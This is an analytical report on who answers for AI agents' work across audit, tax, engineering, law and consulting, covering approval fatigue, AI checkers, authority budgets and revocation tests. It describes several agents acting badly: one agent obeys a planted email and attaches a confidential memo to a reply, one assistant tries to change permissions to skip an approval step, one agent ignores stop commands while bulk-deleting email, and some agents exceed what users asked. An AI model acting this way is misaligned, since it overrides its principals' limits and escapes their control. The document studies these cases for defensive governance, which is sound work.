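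Professional bodies have filled part of the gap. The American Institute of CPAs has issued a practice aid that covers AI use by both companies and their auditors (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026). The IAASB published the first of four guides in November, but the one on using and overseeing AI tools during an engagement is not due until 2027. The series adds no new requirements (Grant Thornton Malta, *AI And Technology In Audit*, 2026).

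PCAOB chair Logothetis has also questioned how much a regulator can learn from individual engagements, arguing in June 2026 that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements" (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). He wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality controls and use individual audit files to check how those controls work in practice. He cited Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Responsibility there had reportedly become too spread out for the firm to enforce its standards.

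The engagement partner often does not control how an AI agent works. The FRC wrote its guidance for the central teams that build audit tools. In one of its examples, auditors must use prompts written by specialists and can consult the central team if they want to change one. Yet the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* states that the firm and the engagement partner both retain full responsibility for audit quality. It is fair to hold partners responsible only if they can refuse to use a tool they don't trust.

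### An audit tool that nobody checks contract by contract

Another of the FRC's examples shows how far an audit firm might reduce human review. An auditor wants to check whether a company has recorded revenue from its contracts correctly. The tool, which has limited autonomy within a workflow that people designed, selects the contracts for the auditor to test:

1. Software divides the contracts into numbered passages.
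2. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds or contingent payments.
3. The model evaluates the terms that need judgment, using a separate prompt for each kind of risk, and asks a person when it is unsure.
4. Ordinary software calculates a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

Suppose the tool gives Alder's sales contracts three points for a contingent payment and two for a right to a refund, and the auditor tests any contract with more than three points. A contract with both terms scores five. If the model misses the contingent payment, the score falls to two and the auditor doesn't test the contract. Lowering the threshold to one would get it tested, but the auditor would also have to test many more contracts.

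In the FRC's hypothetical firm, auditors consider only whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and no one is required to check the classification of each contract. The firm therefore relies heavily on testing the tool before release. By contrast, in the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor must still read the minutes.

The lighter review suits an audit because auditors seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and they can draw on other evidence about revenue. It is much less suited to due diligence, where Alder might lose the target's largest customer if its lawyers miss one change-of-control clause. The lawyers could use a similar score to decide which contracts to read first, but not to skip any.

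### Signing a tax return

In the United States, anyone paid to prepare a federal tax return needs a preparer tax identification number (PTIN). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues these numbers only to individuals, who must renew them every year. The preparer with primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy signs it and enters their PTIN, and the taxpayer also signs.

Circular 230 contains the professional rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent clients before the IRS. It requires individual practitioners to be diligent and requires the people who oversee a firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures. In 2014, a federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* that the IRS could not use Circular 230 to regulate people who only prepare returns.

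The IRS applied these existing duties to generative AI in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) Issues AI Guidance* (2026), practitioners must thoroughly review everything AI creates, including facts, citations and calculations, before it goes to a client or the IRS. They must also understand how the AI system works and where it fails.

Suppose an agent at Alder's accounting firm sorts the year's expenses, decides which of them qualify for a research tax credit and completes the return. The agent cannot obtain a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN), so an accountant has to sign. If the accountant lets the agent add the signature and file the return unread, the IRS will have the name of an accountant who never reviewed the return for Alder.

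The penalty for a missing signature or PTIN is $50 for each failure, before adjustment for inflation. If the return understates the tax because of an unreasonable position, the preparer can owe $1,000 or half the income from preparing it, whichever is greater. Wilful or reckless conduct raises this to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income. These larger penalties give the accountant a reason to check the agent's decision about the credit, since signing an unread return could be reckless.

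An online service that sells returns prepared entirely by an agent is harder to classify. If customers operate it themselves, their returns resemble those prepared with consumer tax software, which name no paid preparer. The tax regulations also don't treat someone who provides only mechanical help, such as typing, as a preparer. But an agent that chooses tax positions does more than that, so the company charging for it could arguably be a paid preparer and need an individual to sign the returns.

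### Responsible charge in engineering

American states license engineers and generally require a licensed engineer to seal the final plans for buildings and public works. The seal shows the engineer's name and licence number. An engineer who applies the seal accepts responsibility for the design.

The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. A model law that many states draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

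This is stricter than the exception Stephens proposed for lawyers, under which a thorough check of the final output would be enough. Suppose an agent designs a drainage system overnight. An engineer has a reasonable claim to responsible charge if they set the design criteria, limited the agent's choices and worked through its decisions in the morning, but not if they first saw the project when the drawings were complete, however carefully they then checked them.

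NSPE's ethics board considered AI-assisted design in Case 24-02. An engineer used unfamiliar AI tools to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce plans for modifying groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against professional articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had inconsistent dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

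The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge of the plans, and criticised the engineer for putting the client's information into an open AI system without permission. It did not object to AI-assisted drafting in itself, and it saw no general duty to tell the client about the use of AI unless the contract required it. Ethics opinions of this kind guide engineers but do not bind state licensing boards. The case concerned tools that draft when asked, so applying it to an agent that works alone overnight is an inference.

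Under the model engineering rules, an engineer who takes over another's unfinished work must develop a complete design file, including the calculations, before accepting responsibility for it. When a lawyer supervising an AI agent leaves, the firm could likewise require the successor to review the agent's assignment, permissions and past actions before it runs again.

### The professions compared

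The table describes US rules. The row for law covers only documents filed in court.

| Profession | Who is named | To whom | For what period | Review required | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing of public companies | Engagement partner | The public | One audit, with a five-year limit on serving as lead partner | Partner's own review before the report's release | PCAOB can discipline the partner and the firm |
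| Tax | Signing preparer | Client and IRS | One return | Under Circular 230, a check of all AI-generated work | Small penalty for no signature or PTIN, and possible discipline for no review |
| Engineering | Engineer who seals the plans | Client, permitting authority and other users of the plans | One set of plans | Control throughout the design | Authority can reject unsealed plans, and sealing without control can cost the engineer's licence |
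| Law | Lawyer who signs | Court and opposing side | One court document | Reasonable inquiry before signing | Court can strike the document or impose penalties |

Law has no equivalent of Form AP, which publicly names a person responsible for each audit. Copying the form exactly would be a mistake, because a register showing that a partner had started work on Alder's purchase could reveal the deal, whereas a public company's audit is no secret. A law firm could provide most of the benefit without publicly disclosing the engagement by naming the supervising lawyer to the client at the start, and to a court or opponent when an agent communicates with them directly.

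The other professions generally lack law's barriers between clients. An accounting firm can audit two direct competitors. Auditors must keep each client's information confidential, and firms may use separate teams when interests conflict, but one auditor's conflict does not normally extend to the whole firm, as a lawyer's does under Rule 1.10. Independence rules mostly address an auditor's ties to the company under audit.

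The FRC's guidance does little to close this gap. It covers only risks to audit quality, not the cybersecurity risk of putting a client's data into cloud-based AI. It also lists earlier audit files among the sources a tool might search. A firm that followed the guidance would still need matter-level permissions to keep one client's figures out of a rival's audit.

Tax law is stricter about information. A federal statute makes it a crime for preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose or misuse information that clients give them for their returns. An agent that used one client's return to advise another could get the firm into serious trouble. But Circular 230's conflict rule applies to the individual practitioner and does not automatically disqualify colleagues. Engineers also owe confidentiality, but their ethics code has no general equivalent of a lawyer's screen.

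### Consulting without a licence

Anyone can call themselves a management consultant. No general licensing body names a responsible person, sets a standard of review or can stop a careless consultant from practising. If Alder hires consultants to plan the merger of two sales teams, it has to get these protections through the contract.

Payment security offers a partial model. Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) describes advice from the council that sets card payment security standards. The council advises organisations to define an AI system's purpose, permissions and data access before deploying it, and to have a suitable person formally accept responsibility for its output. If the system acts without approval for each step, the organisation should also specify when to shut it down and how to reverse its actions. The advice is not binding, but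 a client can put similar terms in a contract.

Alder's contract could name the consultant who is responsible for the agents and require Alder's consent to replace that person. It could confine the agents to Alder's project, end their access on a fixed date and list the actions that need approval. It should give Alder the right to inspect the logs, since no regulator will do so. The consultants will probably want to reuse what they learn, so the contract needs to distinguish general methods from Alder's data.

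A refund clause gives the named consultant's firm a financial reason to check the work. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report, after an academic found invented references in it. The firm had used generative AI for part of the work. The refund did not affect anyone's right to work as a consultant.

Contracts protect clients with bargaining power far better than those that must accept a consultant's standard terms, which often cap liability. Contracts also give outsiders few rights. If an agent's faulty analysis leads Alder to dismiss 50 salespeople, Alder may have a claim against the consultants, but the salespeople usually cannot enforce the contract.

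## Whether one professional can supervise an agent's work

An engineer is allowed to seal a design only after controlling the work throughout. A partner who is responsible for an AI agent's work may have far less control over it, so it is unclear how much assurance the partner's name gives a client.

### A name without control

To make lawyers answer for AI work, National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) proposes that software mark each AI draft an attorney has approved and record who approved it and when. The objection is that this record proves only that somebody clicked a button. A lawyer's name on the file is worthless if that lawyer cannot see, understand or stop what the agent does.

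A partner could easily fail on all three counts. An agent can open hundreds of documents in Alder's data room while the partner is in a meeting, so the partner sees the finished memo but not the steps. The partner may not know why the agent graded a clause as low risk. If the agent sends an email, it arrives before anyone can object. Meyers and Adler (2026) argue in *Who supervises the system?* that lawyers used to check an answer but must now supervise "a system of delegated decisions". Meyers runs the American law firm Akerman, and Adler directs its AI governance.

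The law firm Katten writes in *When AI Runs Itself* (2026) that most frameworks for governing AI assume a human can observe, evaluate and intervene, and it doubts that this assumption will last. In the July attack on Hugging Face, no agent alerted a researcher, and OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking it. A partner has far fewer agents to watch than OpenAI had, but much less technical expertise.

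### Moral crumple zones and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) described what can happen to people who are responsible for systems they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped, because the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot started to correct the mistake. All 228 people on board died. American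 news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

Elish points out that the autopilot met its certification standard as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. The standard did not cover failures in how the pilots and the software worked together, so on paper only the pilots could have failed.

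A law firm could put an associate in the same position. Suppose the firm's technology team chooses an agent's permissions, while the associate receives 40 alerts a night and is recorded as its supervisor. If the agent sends Alder's file to the wrong person, the software has worked as configured and the associate has approved the email. Partners face less of this risk because they can more easily refuse to use a tool.

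Elish studied public blame rather than legal liability, and she does not claim that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The technicians largely escaped blame. Investigators had spent months studying the causes and had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

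The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004, that nobody would be fairly to blame. His argument, known as the responsibility gap, runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine will do.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. For some harmful acts, therefore, nobody is responsible.

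A partner cannot predict every email an agent will write, but can decide whether it may send email at all. Someone who gives an unpredictable system that power can fairly be held responsible for taking the risk. The argument that nobody is responsible for what such a system does overlooks these earlier choices. Even when no individual is clearly responsible, a client can still claim against the firm, but the firm may unfairly blame whoever was working most closely with the agent.

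### The time it takes to check the work

Suppose Alder's data room holds 2,000 documents, including the 400 contracts, and the agent summarises all of them. A partner who spends three minutes comparing each summary with its source needs 100 hours. Few clients would pay for those hours on top of the agent.

The partner could instead check a random sample of 300, which takes 15 hours. If every summary in the sample is correct, the partner can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is no higher than about 1%, because at that rate the chance of drawing 300 correct summaries would be about 0.99^300, or 5%. That still allows up to 20 wrong summaries in the data room. Correcting for the sample being drawn from only 2,000 documents lowers the maximum to 18.

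The calculation is correct only if the partner notices every error in the sample. If the partner notices only half of them, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of 2%, or 40 documents.

Random sampling is even less useful for finding a single disastrous mistake. If the agent misread one clause in the contract with the target's largest customer, a sample of 300 documents has a 15% chance of including that contract. To raise the chance to 95%, the partner would have to read 1,900 documents. A random sample is as likely to include a parking lease with a wrong date as the contract with a clause that could lose Alder the customer.

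The partner should therefore read the most valuable contracts whatever the sample shows. Reading the 50 that bring in the most revenue would take two and a half hours at three minutes each, though contracts that important deserve longer. The list should come from the target's accounts, not the agent, because an agent that misread a contract may also have ranked it as unimportant. This check could still miss a small contract with an unlimited liability clause.

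Checking finished work has another limit, which is that it comes too late for anything the agent has already sent.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Asking a person to approve each act beforehand solves the timing problem, but people stop reading the requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which a thief floods somebody's phone with login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop.

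The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But many users have also arranged to see fewer requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

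To test whether people read permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

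These results probably exaggerate the problem for lawyers somewhat. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a lawyer could lose a client or a licence. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Still, a lawyer would have to be several times more careful than the testers to catch even half of the dangerous requests.

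Automation bias also affects how people read legal work. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron, who works for an Italian association of AI professionals, describes a trainee who hands a partner a research note drafted with AI. The note cites six real cases correctly, and the partner approves it without checking the reasoning. A junior's own note usually has hedged sentences or thin paragraphs where the junior was unsure, but an AI draft tends to read as finished throughout.

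Patron argues that checking citations catches only the crudest errors. A note can cite real cases and still misread the facts or apply the wrong legal test. He reports that one database lists 2,149 court cases worldwide with confirmed or suspected material fabricated by AI. The database would not include a plausible note that cited real cases but reached the wrong conclusion.

### Approving only the serious acts

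A firm can reduce the number of approval requests by requiring approval only for consequential or irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million agent actions and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 2,000 actions in a day would need 16 approvals for irreversible actions, few enough for a partner to read each request properly.

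The 0.8% is a rough guide at best, because Claude made the classifications and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions. An agent that corresponds with the other side all day will take many more actions that nobody can undo.

A harder problem is deciding which acts are serious. Software might class opening Birch's board paper as harmless because it changes nothing in the document system, but once an agent working for Alder has read the paper, that can't be undone. A research note is easy to delete, yet it may persuade a client to drop a good claim. Patron would sort AI work by the consequences of a mistake. A lawyer would read a covering letter in the ordinary way but test the reasoning in any note that will decide whether a client sues. This is a better guide than reversibility alone, although somebody has to judge the consequences before seeing the work.

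Several small acts can also add up to a serious one. An agent might ask the seller's lawyers ten routine questions, each too minor to need approval, that together reveal what Alder is worried about. Selective approval works well for sending, filing and paying, where the serious act is a single step that software can detect. It offers little protection against gradual disclosure or bad analysis.

### The human at the helm

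Another approach is for the lawyer to do most of the supervision before the agent starts, by setting its limits, and then to deal with exceptions. The legal software company Filevine, writing in National Law Review, calls this being "at the helm", as opposed to being "in the loop" and checking output afterwards.

Filevine sorts tasks into green, yellow and red. The agent does green tasks, such as scheduling and filing documents in folders, without review. For yellow tasks, such as research memos, a lawyer decides whether to accept what the agent proposes, using links from each claim to its source. The agent may not act on its own on red tasks, which include final settlement negotiations. A lawyer must also click to release any email to a client, an opponent or a court.

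People seem to examine plans more closely than individual requests. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes a Plan Mode in which Claude shows its intended steps and the user can edit them before it acts. Claude Code users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users who reject a plan presumably just prefer a different method, but they have to read the plan to know that. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce fatigue.

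Supervision also changes as people gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving every step to watching and intervening, and argues that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. That conclusion is reasonable, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful oversight, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

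Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A lawyer cannot test a merger agreement by running it, and may need as much skill and time to check a clause as to write it.

Managing by exception also depends on the system recognising exceptions. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Series Introduction And Part 1* warns that agents can gradually stop doing what people think they are doing while every indicator looks normal. If Alder's agent misreads a clause with complete confidence, it raises no flag, so the partner never checks the clause. When the agent does raise a flag, the partner may be out of practice, as the Air France pilots were, and may have only minutes to understand a problem that the software could not handle.

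A firm can reduce both risks by dividing the work into stages. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) reports that general counsel at one event preferred staged work with set checkpoints to one broad instruction. For Alder's review, the partner could check the first 20 summaries before the agent starts the other 1,980. A misunderstanding about what counts as a change of control would probably show up in those 20, when it is still easy to fix.

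### AI systems that check other agents

An AI checker can examine every action without tiring. Anthropic's auto mode uses one, a second model, in place of most human approvals. Before a risky action runs, the checker compares it with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step then reasons about the flagged actions to clear false alarms.

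Anthropic gave this checker the same dangerous commands that it had shown the 1,053 testers. The totals it published imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Checker allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The checker blocked 89% of the commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

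The checker did worse on a harder test, missing 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Anthropic's agents did more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

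Lawyers could use checkers for more than permissions. In *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, O'Grady and O'Grady (2025) propose an agent that acts as a firm's ethics counsel and reviews every step of a case. Their example is a real case in which an asylum lawyer forgot to send the documents needed to begin a biometric check before the hearing. Their agent would notice the filing and remind the lawyer of the deadline. They also think these agents could counter biases such as lawyers' tendency to reason towards the result that suits them.

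In another of their examples, the agent notices that the asylum client's interests may conflict with those of a new client. Noticing this would require information about both clients, so a firm with ethical walls should give each matter its own checker and leave conflicts to its separate conflicts system.

Shared errors are the main weakness of AI checkers. Suppose an agent misreads 20 of 2,000 clauses, and a checker normally misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, two errors get through. But a checker built on the same model may misread the same ambiguous wording in the same way. If it misses 60% of the agent's errors, 12 get through, and the partner receives summaries that a second system has marked as correct.

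Anthropic's figures show some overlap even between the commands that software and people miss. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Together they would have caught 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the 89% the checker caught alone.

A checker is most useful when it works differently from the agent. A model from another company may help, though companies train their models on much of the same text. A simple program can compare every date and sum in a summary with the source document. It cannot catch a misunderstood clause, but it will not misread the document in the same way as the agent. The firm has to choose the checker, test it and decide what happens when it blocks something, so a person is still responsible for it.

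The best arrangement for Alder's review combines the three approaches. The partner approves the plan and its limits, software and an AI checker examine every action, and the partner personally approves anything that leaves the firm. This leaves the partner time to read the most important contracts, a task that neither the limits nor the approvals can replace.

### How many agents one person can supervise

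Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who usually runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. For work that touches other teams, he goes back to reviewing each item. This is one person's habit when working with code, reported by the company that sells the product.

The American Bar Association's Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require reasonable efforts at supervision but do not limit how many people or agents one person may supervise. Financial regulation has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems, as Katten notes, but that duty does not by itself limit how much each person supervises. Medicine offers a rare example of a fixed limit. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays an anesthesiologist for directing at most four procedures at once. The doctor must take part in the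 most demanding stages of each procedure and stay available for emergencies.

The number of decisions that reach the supervisor is a better basis for a limit than a fixed ratio of agents to supervisors, because some agents need much more supervision than others. Twenty copies of an agent summarising leases under one approved plan may need less attention than two agents negotiating with different opponents. If a partner has T minutes a day for supervision, and each agent produces q decisions a day that take the partner t minutes each, the partner can supervise at most T ÷ (q × t) agents. With 90 minutes available and six decisions per agent at five minutes each, the limit is three agents.

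This is an average, and the days when several agents need help at once matter more. All three agents may need help on the afternoon before a closing, when the partner is busiest. A firm should leave spare time in the partner's schedule, or have the agents wait when the queue gets too long. Agents on separate matters also take more effort to supervise, because the partner has to recall a different client's facts each time.

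The limit is of little use if the firm doesn't know how many agents it has. Most of the general counsel at the Legal 500 event recognised that even listing their companies' agents was difficult, because some come inside vendors' products and employees build others without approval.

### When blame is fair

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss say that human oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. Supervising lawyers also need to be competent in the legal work and understand how the agent tends to fail.

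A firm can provide or withhold each condition. Competence means the partner could do the review without the agent. The partner has enough time if the firm counts supervision as work and reduces the partner's other duties. Information includes a record from the systems the agent used, not just the agent's own account. The power to stop includes a control that stops the agent immediately and the right to refuse a tool without justifying the refusal to the technology committee.

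If the firm provides all of this and the partner approves requests unread, it is fair to blame the partner. But if it assigns the partner 15 agents and a full caseload, most of the blame belongs to the managers who made that decision. The partner still shares some of the blame, because a lawyer who agrees to supervise work that no one could supervise has misled the client, and should have refused or asked for fewer agents.

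An associate is less able to refuse the role, so a firm should hesitate to name one as the only supervisor. The firm should also record any request from a supervisor for more time or for narrower permissions for the agent. After a failure, that record would help distinguish a careless supervisor from one who had warned the firm and got no help.

Firms can test whether supervisors read the requests they approve by copying Anthropic's experiment. The software occasionally replaces a request with one that is plainly wrong, such as sending Alder's price to the seller, and never carries out the false request. If a partner approves most of these, the firm should cut the number of requests or agents before it relies on that partner's approval again.

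## An authority budget for one engagement, worked through

A firm usually sets the limits on an agent's scope, duration and anonymity in several systems, but the partner who supervises the agent needs to see them in one place. An authority budget can list all the limits for one engagement, including which acts need a human's approval, in a page or less.

### Tsipursky's two proposals

*Legal AI Agents Need Matter-Specific Authority Budgets* (LawFuel, 8 October 2026), by Gleb Tsipursky, who runs the consultancy Disaster Avoidance Experts, proposes authority budgets for legal matters. Tsipursky starts from the limits firms place on their staff. A junior lawyer may review documents but not settle the case, and a billing administrator may prepare an invoice but not move client money. Similarly, a research agent could be allowed to retrieve cases but not contact the court.

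In a November article for Legal Reader, he added the action receipt. The system that accepts the agent's action, such as the document store or the mail server, makes the receipt, so the firm doesn't depend on the agent's own report of what it did. The receipt identifies the matter, the person who authorised the work, the agent and its tools. It records the data they accessed, the change they proposed, the permission that covered it, any approval and the result. When the agent's authority ends, the receipt lists the jobs the system cancelled, so an auditor can tell whether the whole workflow stopped or only the chat.

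Both are opinion articles, and Tsipursky reports no trial of either idea. He discloses that he helps organisations adopt AI, so he has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they can use agents safely. He partly relies on the Hugging Face attack and warnings about human extinction, which are weak evidence about an agent that reviews contracts. But he acknowledges that a law firm can get into trouble with a much less capable agent whose permissions exceed its task, and that risk is enough to justify a budget.

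Advertising already has something close to a receipt. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* reports that since June the agency Rise has been testing agents that buy advertising for a supermarket. PubMatic, an advertising technology company, time-stamps and stores every change the agents make. Such records are therefore practical, although nobody has published figures on how many mistakes they catch.

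### A budget for a two-week review

Suppose Alder now wants to buy a smaller company, Cedar, and its lawyers have two weeks to review Cedar's contracts. The partner might approve this budget:

| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| Client and matter | Alder, purchase of Cedar |
| Supervising professional | The partner, with a second partner as deputy |
| May read | Cedar's data room, the matter's own folder and cleared precedents |
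| May write | The contract table and draft memo, in one working folder that keeps old versions |
| Needs approval each time | Sending a message outside the firm; removing a contract from the review list |
| Forbidden | Signing, filing, deleting, changing permissions or billing entries, and anything this table does not allow |
| Pace | At most 200 saved changes an hour |
| Credential life | 15 minutes, renewable during a run of up to one hour |
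| End date | 6 p.m. on the second Friday, or sooner if the deal closes or collapses, or Alder dismisses the firm |
| Sub-agents | Two at a time, read-only, unable to start others |

The software blocks anything the table does not allow, so the partner doesn't have to foresee every harmful act. Tsipursky would let an agent change permissions or billing entries with approval. A contract review requires neither, and forbidding both means the partner has no approval requests for them to read.

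Sending needs approval because it is hard to undo. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software that reverses agents' changes, warns of this in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). But a lawyer can restore a memo that the agent has spoiled, because the firm's working folder keeps old versions.

The rule about removing contracts comes from software engineering. A talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) recommended requiring a second key, held by a human, for operations that can fail without anyone noticing. If an agent wrongly switches a software test back on, somebody notices when the test fails, but a test it wrongly switches off may stay off undetected. Similarly, a contract that the agent wrongly adds to the review list wastes a few minutes, while one that it wrongly removes may go unread. The pace limit, which comes from the same talk, refills every hour and caps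 the damage from an agent stuck in a loop.

Each approval should cover a single act. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a system that records exactly what the user agreed to, checks the agent's request against that record and accepts it only once. Unused approvals expire. For an email to Cedar's lawyers, the record would fix the recipient, the text and the attachments, so swapping an attachment would require a new approval. The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. For sensitive messages, the system can require something only the partner can provide, such as a fingerprint.

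Sub-agents receive no more authority than the agent that started them. The budget should also cover all the agents on the matter together. Tsipursky, who makes a version of the proposal for network operators in *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, points out that agents which combine credentials and tools can have more power than any one permission screen suggests. If one agent could read the data room, another could send email freely and both could open the working folder, the pair could send Cedar's contracts to anyone.

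### Five events during the review

On the third day, the agent finds a link to Birch's board paper in an old precedent and tries to open it. The paper is outside the folders in the budget, so the document store denies access. The receipt records the attempt and the denial, but should identify the paper only by a reference number, since its title could reveal Birch's plans to Alder's team. If a copy were misfiled in Alder's folder, the agent could still open it, and the receipt would show an ordinary permitted read. Once somebody noticed the mistake, the firm could use that receipt to find every draft the agent saved after opening the paper.

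Next, Cedar's lawyers write that Alder's finance director has agreed to share the draft memo, and they ask for it by the end of the day. An associate files the email in the matter folder, where the agent reads it and prepares a reply with the memo attached. The mail server holds the reply for approval. The partner calls the finance director, learns that there was no such agreement and refuses to approve the reply. The receipt shows the proposed reply, the email that prompted it and the refusal.

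A less obvious request could still succeed. If the email says that a major customer has waived its right to end its contract, the agent may change that contract's rating from high risk to low. The budget allows the agent to edit the table, so the change needs no approval. The receipt links the edit to the email, but somebody has to read the receipt to notice. A partner with approval fatigue might also have released the memo.

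In the second week, the partner goes on leave with two messages awaiting approval. The agent can't send them, and the firm's software pauses the agent's runs until the deputy accepts responsibility. The handover receipt names both partners and lists the pending messages, which the deputy must review from scratch.

An agent might try to get round the delay. The Biometric Update article describes a test in which somebody told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permissions directly. Cedar's review budget forbids such a change, and the receipt for the refused attempt would alert the deputy. But the pause depends on someone recording the partner's leave. If the partner instead gives a secretary the password, the receipts will show valid approvals in the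 partner's name. Requiring a fingerprint would stop the secretary, but not a partner who approves everything while on leave.

The seller then asks for another month. At 6 p.m. on the second Friday the agent's authority ends, even though the review is unfinished, and the partner has to approve a new budget. The receipt records the old end date, the new one and every other change. If only 40 contracts remain, the partner could limit the agent to those and stop it from editing the finished part of the table. A partner in a hurry, though, may change only the date, which gives the agent a month of broad authority for perhaps two days' work. Any mistake already in the table also carries over.

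On Wednesday the partner approves an email asking Cedar's lawyers for documents, to be sent at 8 a.m. on Friday. The lawyers deliver the documents, and the deal finally closes on Thursday. Closing ends the budget, so the firm's queue cancels the email and the receipt lists it among the cancelled jobs.

Approval requests can outlast a deal too. Cloudflare's *Actions*, a guide for software developers, explains that an agent's action can wait for approval and resume later from a dashboard, even when nobody is connected to the original session. This is convenient for a busy partner, but a partner who clicks "approve" the following week could release a message about a finished deal unless the software checks the budget again before sending. The software also can't recall a message that an outside service has already accepted for later delivery. Somebody can use the receipt to identify the service,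 then try to cancel the message there or warn the recipient.

### Testing whether revocation works

An agent may not stop when told to. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent sort her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and, despite several stop commands from her phone, continued until she shut down the process. To stop an agent, a firm should withdraw the agent's permissions in the systems it uses, and should check in advance that this works.

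Tsipursky outlines a test in his Legal Reader article. With one addition, at step 2, it runs as follows:

1. Create a test matter without any client data. Give the agent harmless tasks, such as saving a blank memo, emailing a mailbox that the firm owns and fetching a dummy contract.
2. Run some of the tasks to confirm that they work, and leave the others pending.
3. Withdraw the agent's permission and note the time.
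4. Retry each pending task through every connector, queue and outside portal until all of them refuse.
5. Compare the systems' own logs with the action receipts and the record of human approvals.
6. Ask an independent evaluator to reproduce the result.

Without the second step, a broken connector would look like a successful revocation. A blocked agent could also appear to have succeeded, because Cloudflare's software can keep a ledger of completed actions and, if the same request arrives twice, return the earlier result without acting again. This prevents double payments, but to keep it from distorting the revocation test, the retries should use tasks that the agent has never completed.

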